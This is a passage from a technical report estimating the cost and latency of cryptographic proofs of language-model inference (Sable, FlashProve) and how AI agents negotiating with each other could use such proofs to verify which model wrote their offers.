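Sable's measurements give a rough idea of what attention would cost at 128,000 tokens. Its proving time for Qwen2.5-32B fits a formula with three parts:

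> time in seconds ≈ 39 + 0.0101 · S + 0.00000072 · S²

Here S is the length of a single text in tokens. The first part is work that does not depend on the text, the second grows with each token, and the third is attention. (Each of the 2,560 heads computes about S²/2 scores, at 0.56 nanoseconds per score.)

| Tokens | Fixed and per-token work | Attention | Total | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
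|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 80 s | 12 s | 92 s | 0.71 |
| 16,384 | 205 s | 193 s | 398 s | 0.76 |
| 128,000 | 22 minutes | 3.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 hours | 8.3 days | 8.4 days | 23 |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and Solberg's 96 GB card already runs out of memory at 32,768 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, attention would take 90% of the time and the proof would cost about $9. At a million tokens, the cost per parameter and token would return almost to zkLLM's level.

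Running the model also takes longer per token as the text gets longer, so the overhead grows less than the proving time. An ordinary run uses about 512 additions and multiplications for each score. At 128,000 tokens, the model needs about 2.2 times as many operations per token as at 4,096, while the proof takes 4.5 times as long per token, so the overhead would roughly double.

Servers also avoid repeating work during long conversations by reusing stored values, which cover over 95% of the prompt in the dataset behind *AgentX*. The server processes only the newest 5%, but a prover that starts over each round has to process the whole prompt, which would multiply its overhead by about 20. One proof at the end of the conversation would avoid the repetition but would come too late for a customer who needs assurance in every round.

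Frontier models often write long private reasoning before they answer. If an agent writes 20,000 hidden tokens before a 100-token offer, the prover has to cover 201 times as many generated tokens as the other side sees. At Sable's $16 per million tokens, that raises the cost of proving the offer from 0.16 to 32 cents. Using Sable would also reveal the reasoning, because its verifier needs the whole text, and the reasoning would not fit into FlashProve's 1,024 tokens.

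FlashProve doesn't cover random sampling, but including it need not add much proving time. In Sable, sampling at temperature 1 added 304 lookups to a proof with 108 billion, and the difference in proving time was too small to measure.

The number of requests is a larger obstacle. One H100 running FlashProve at full speed can prove about 9.5 million tokens a day. A service that processed a trillion tokens a day with a model like Llama 4 Maverick would need about 105,000 of these GPUs to prove every reply. Proving a random 1% of replies, as Song suggests, would take about 1,050.

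### Whether the cost will keep falling

Existing provers could clearly be faster. Solberg estimated in advance that Sable would take about 38 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 254 seconds for 16,384, but it took 92.5 and 398. Much of the gap for the shorter text comes from waiting, some of which better code could remove. FlashProve is faster on mixtures of experts, which suggests that Sable's approach to them is far from the fastest possible. Provers could also make more use of tensor cores.

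This work also has more money and labor behind it than in 2024, when three people published zkLLM. Attestable has raised $20 million. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes proofs of which model version is running as technically tractable and commercially useful, partly because developers want protection against insiders who might tamper with a model. Constantin reports that Anthropic's Claude helped build FlashProve. If AI systems take over more of this engineering, provers could improve faster than one would expect from the number of specialists.

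Some of the largest gains, however, cannot be repeated. Sable's field elements already fit into a single 32-bit word, so smaller fields cannot bring another comparable saving on current GPUs, and the move from elliptic curves to hashes was also a one-time gain. Even if Solberg reached his estimated times, the overhead against his own server would still be a factor of 20 for the shorter text and 26 for the longer one. Those estimates could be off by a factor of two, but getting far below them would probably require a new protocol that commits to fewer values or uses fewer lookups.

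A prover's overhead cannot fall below 1 compared with an equally efficient run, because the prover has to run the model at least once to obtain the intermediate values. If overhead kept falling three- to fourfold a year, FlashProve's 72 to 94 would reach 1 in three to four years. The trend therefore has to slow by about 2030, and probably well before, since committing to the values and proving them also takes computation. Once overhead stops falling, proofs could get cheaper only as fast as running the model does.

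This limit does not apply to the time a single conversation takes, because a prover can process the finished reply in one pass. Solberg's server takes about 20 seconds to produce a 512-token reply to a 4,096-token prompt, but less than two seconds to prefill a text as long as the prompt and reply combined. A proof that took 10 times as long as prefill would therefore take less time than writing the reply.

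## Whether a proof can be ready in time for a negotiation between AI agents

Two agents can miss a deal that would benefit both because each knows something the other doesn't. The seller of a used car may truthfully say that it runs well, but the buyer can't rely on this, since the seller of a bad car would say the same. Hammond and colleagues use this example in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They point out that such distrust already leaves good cars unsold and leads people to spend effort on deception and on detecting it, and money on inspectors. More generally, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary procedure without outside subsidies can ensure that every worthwhile sale takes place.

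AI agents could use proofs of inference to inspect each other when they negotiate. With current provers, one proof at the end of a negotiation takes about two minutes, while generating a proof before every message can add more than half an hour to the negotiation.

### Why the ability to disclose is not enough

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries that might go to war over a territory. Country 1 offers a split, and country 2 accepts or fights. Suppose a war does each side damage worth a tenth of the territory's value, and country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Fighting is then worth 0.7 of the territory's value to a strong country 2 and 0.1 to a weak one.

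If country 1 thinks there is only a 10% chance that country 2 has a strong army, its best offer is 0.1. A weak country 2 accepts this, and country 1 gets 0.82 on average, compared with 0.3 if it offered enough to satisfy a strong country 2. A strong country 2 therefore fights, although both countries would have preferred any split that gave country 2 between 0.7 and 0.9.

Country 2 could invite inspectors to confirm its strength, but they would also learn where its defenses are weak. Country 1 could then use that knowledge to make a sneak attack. It would not risk one otherwise, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. After an inspection, a strong country 2 would get an offer of 0.7, no more than it expects from war, and would suffer the sneak attack as well. It therefore refuses the inspectors, and the two countries still go to war.

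DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each side submits a device, such as a computer program, whose behavior can depend on the other side's device. If the devices match, they disclose both sides' secrets and carry out an agreed plan, which can rule out the sneak attack. If one side deviates by submitting a different device, the other side's device discloses nothing to it and punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support every feasible outcome in which each side expects at least as much as it could get while being punished, including every efficient one.

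The solution requires each side to verify the other's device, which DiGiovanni and Clifton considered beyond the systems of 2023. For a language-model agent, the device is the model and its instructions. A proof of inference shows that the committed model wrote a message, but an auditor still has to check how that model behaves, including whether it follows its side of the plan.

### How long agents bargain

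Experiments with bargaining agents usually report the number of rounds rather than the time taken. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents with private information took 2.98 rounds on average, while theory predicted 1.25. Sellers often opened with an offer that didn't separate the types of buyers, and buyers who opened well kept haggling over the price after the quantity was settled. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) counts a negotiation as a draw after ten turns, and *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) allows up to 30 rounds.

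Sending messages between agents takes almost no time, so how long a negotiation takes depends on how fast the models write. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) measured message delays of about 1 to 11 milliseconds in short runs with 5 to 12 agents, which were simple scripts without language models.

According to NVIDIA, a server with eight Blackwell GPUs can generate over 1,000 tokens per second for a single user of Llama 4 Maverick. Solberg's server for Qwen2.5-32B takes 37.4 milliseconds per token. A negotiation of three rounds, with each side writing a 100-token message per round, would take 0.6 seconds at NVIDIA's speed and about 25 seconds at Solberg's. If each agent also wrote 2,000 tokens of private reasoning before every message, the times would be about 13 seconds and 8 minutes. By these estimates, which are based on writing speeds, a two-minute delay could be most of a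 negotiation or a small part of it.

### Four times to deliver a proof

An agent can demand a proof with each message before making its next move, so that it never answers a model it hasn't verified. This is the right choice if the agent is about to disclose something like a weak point, because it can't take the information back. But each proof must cover the message being answered as well as the reply, so the prover can't start until that message has arrived and the reply has been written. This causes a delay in every round.

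The agents can also negotiate without proofs and agree that the contract takes effect only after each owner has proved all of her agent's messages. A new question then makes the text longer but doesn't require another proof. This protects both owners from being bound by a contract negotiated with a substituted model, but it doesn't protect secrets their agents have already told that model. An owner who regrets the deal can also escape it by withholding the proof and blaming a technical fault.

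An owner can prove her model's test results, or its answers to a published list of questions, before the negotiation begins. This adds no delay to the negotiation, but it doesn't show that the same model wrote the offers made during it. With greedy decoding, where the model always takes the token with the highest score, the owner can reuse a stored proof whenever the same prompt comes up again. With random sampling, the other side supplies a fresh random number, so the owner needs a new proof even for a repeated prompt.

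If the other side can choose only from a short list, the owner could prepare a proof for every choice in advance. At Sable's 92.5 seconds per proof, 100 possible opening offers would take one GPU 2.6 hours. Two rounds with 100 choices each would take 10.7 days, so this works only for very simple negotiations.

**Afterwards, against a deposit.** The deal takes effect at once, and each owner loses a deposit D if her proof is missing or invalid. Suppose cheating gains her g, which she keeps, and the other side demands a proof with probability q. Cheating loses money on average if

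> q · D > g

If an owner could gain $1,000 by cheating, a deposit slightly above $1,000 is enough when she always has to deliver a proof. If the chance that she has to deliver one is 1%, she has to deposit more than $100,000. New questions only add to the later proof. But a deposit can't undo a disclosure, and an honest owner could lose her deposit if the prover fails. Song's target for honest services is a failure probability of at most 2⁻²⁰ per response, about one in a million, even if someone designs the prompt to cause a failure.

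### Ten proofs or one

The table shows the wait for one proof on one GPU with a 100 Mbps connection. FlashProve's figures are for a request proved on its own.

| | Sable, 4,096 tokens | FlashProve, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Proving | 92.5 s | 59 s |
| Sending | 11.3 s | 1.5 s |
| Checking | 18.8 s | 17 s |
| Total | 123 s | 78 s |

Solberg's server takes 1.86 seconds to read the prompt and write the 16-token reply that Sable's proof covers, so the full wait is 66 times as long.

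Suppose two agents running on Qwen2.5-32B negotiate for ten rounds. Each agent starts with 2,096 tokens of instructions, and both send a 100-token message each round, so each agent's context reaches 4,096 tokens by the end. Writing all 20 messages takes about 80 seconds.

If one owner proves each of her agent's messages before sending it, the ten texts grow from 2,296 to 4,096 tokens. The formula fitted to Sable's measurements gives a total proving time of 789 seconds, though this extrapolates to texts shorter than any Solberg timed. If sending and checking take as long as they do for the full text, they add about 300 seconds, for a total of about 18 minutes.

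Often both sides will want proofs. If each agent has to wait for the other side's proof before replying, the delays add up to 36 minutes over ten rounds. If each side instead makes one proof at the end, the owners can prove their texts at the same time on separate GPUs, and the wait stays at about two minutes, almost 18 times shorter.

Sable would need a small change to prove the whole exchange, because its proofs cover one prompt followed by one reply. The new proof would have to check the choice of tokens in ten separate places, but the extra work should be small because the pass computes the scores at every position anyway. Sable's lack of secrecy is a more serious limit, since it makes the two-minute figure realistic only for open models whose instructions the other side may read.

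### Secret weights

FlashProve hides the weights, and its 78-second wait is shorter than Sable's, but for a much shorter text. Besides the 39-minute commitment before the first negotiation, Razzaq mentions that the client downloads about 6.5 MB once per commitment.

Ten rounds of 200 tokens each don't fit into 1,024 tokens, even without instructions. Three rounds, the average in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, take up 600 tokens. That leaves 424 for the owner's instructions and the model's private reasoning, which is not enough if the agent needs the terms of a complicated contract.

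The 78-second figure also depends on the other side accepting FlashProve's looser, optional policy. Under the default policy, one GPU would need about 47 minutes to prove the 300 tokens that an agent writes in three rounds.

Another limitation is that FlashProve can't verify random sampling, so a bargaining agent has to use greedy decoding, which always picks the top token. The agent then makes the same offer whenever it reads the same text, so it can't bluff at random, and an opponent can learn its habits from repeated negotiations. Greedy decoding is also a problem for DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, which lets both sides base their actions on a shared random signal. The owners could work around this by choosing a random number together and adding it to both agents' prompts, although a language model may not reliably follow an instruction such as "accept if the number is below 30".

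FlashProve-Next, which also hides the instructions, can handle multi-turn conversations because each response includes a commitment to the conversation's state, and the next response continues from that state. But even with small models, it is currently too slow for anything except proofs delivered afterwards.

### What would bring the wait below one second

Even a one-second delay would be long for agents that exchange messages in a tenth of a second. Even after the proof is generated, sending and checking it takes 30 seconds with Sable and over 18 with FlashProve. Sending Sable's proof in a third of a second would require a connection of 3.4 gigabits per second. A recursive proof would be much smaller, but the hashing alone would add 5.5 to 12 seconds, depending on which of Solberg's measurements applies. Checking might be easier to speed up, since Song reports a verifier that checks one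 kind of 8 MiB proof in about 10 milliseconds.

Cutting Sable's proving time from 92.5 seconds to one would take at least 93 GPUs, even if they divided the work perfectly. The current protocol can't reach one second with any number of GPUs, because each layer requires about 4,600 very short sumcheck rounds that must run one after another and take 80 milliseconds in total. Over 64 layers, these short rounds take 5.1 seconds, no matter how many GPUs share the longer ones.

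A different protocol could prove the layers in parallel, as NanoZK does. In Solberg's profile, a layer takes 0.26 seconds to commit, 1.01 seconds to prove and 0.30 seconds for the final steps. With one GPU per layer, a proof would take about 1.6 seconds, plus the time to combine the results. If better code also cut the single-GPU time to the 38 seconds that Solberg originally estimated, 64 GPUs could finish in 0.6 seconds. Nobody has built such a prover for a model of this size. The best measured gain from splitting the work is the roughly tenfold increase in throughput that Gailly and colleagues achieved with DeepProve.

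Together, the GPUs would do about as much work as one GPU does now, but they would have to be available throughout the negotiation. Reserving 64 GPUs for 80 seconds at $2.50 an hour each costs $3.60, compared with 6.4 cents for a single proof today.

At Sable's rate of 0.71 picoseconds per parameter per token, a proof of 4,096 tokens would take at most one second for models with up to 340 million parameters. This extrapolation is optimistic, because small models take more time per parameter. A tenfold penalty, like the one in zkLLM's measurements, would lower the limit to 34 million. The smallest model of known size in *The Automated but Risky Game* has 7 billion parameters, and its proof would take 20 seconds at Sable's rate. If a smaller model negotiates badly, it could easily lose its owner more than a slow proof would.

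Shortening the text helps little, because the work that doesn't depend on length takes about 39 seconds with Sable and 52 with FlashProve. Proving less about the same text is more promising. In a test on a live run of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Song's prover took 1.49 seconds and the check took 23 milliseconds, but the prover proved a narrower statement and made public the blocks of weights it used. Other sampled checks take only milliseconds, and trusted hardware adds little delay, but both provide only part of the guarantee.

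The owners could also have a small program decide when to disclose a secret or accept an offer, using a short, fixed rule, while the model writes the messages. The other side may then only need a proof about the rule, which would take far less computation than a proof about 32 billion weights. This works only if the owners can write the condition down precisely. They would still need a language model to judge whether an opponent's offer meets a vague condition.

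The table shows how long it would take for proving time on one GPU to reach one second if it kept falling at the rates estimated for 2024 to 2026. The lower rates correct for newer GPUs, and the lowest also corrects for batching.

| Yearly decline in cost | From Sable's 92.5 s | From FlashProve's 59 s |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold | 2.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 2.6-fold | 4.7 years | 4.3 years |
| 1.8-fold | 7.7 years | 6.9 years |

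These extrapolations put the date between 2029 and 2034, and even the later date could be too early. An ordinary server running Qwen2.5-32B with FP8 weights takes 0.46 seconds to process 4,096 tokens on Solberg's GPU. A one-second proof on that GPU would take only about twice as long, and no known protocol comes close to that. Reaching one second on a single GPU will probably require much faster chips as well as better provers. Owners who can pay for many GPUs could get there sooner by splitting the proof among them.

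### When minutes matter

Most high-value contracts don't need a proof within a second. If two companies' agents negotiate a delivery worth $50,000, a final proof from each side adds about two minutes and costs 13 cents in total at Sable's prices. A human inspector would take longer and charge more. For a 10-cent purchase, such as a single database query, the proofs would cost more than the purchase itself, and the agents would do better to rely on deposits and occasional checks.

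Two minutes can also matter in a large deal if the price is moving. Suppose the market price of the $50,000 delivery changes by 0.2% while the provers are running. One owner could now get a deal $100 better elsewhere, and she can escape the old one by withholding her proof. To discourage this, each owner could put down a deposit of more than $100 before the talks begin and lose it if she withholds her proof.
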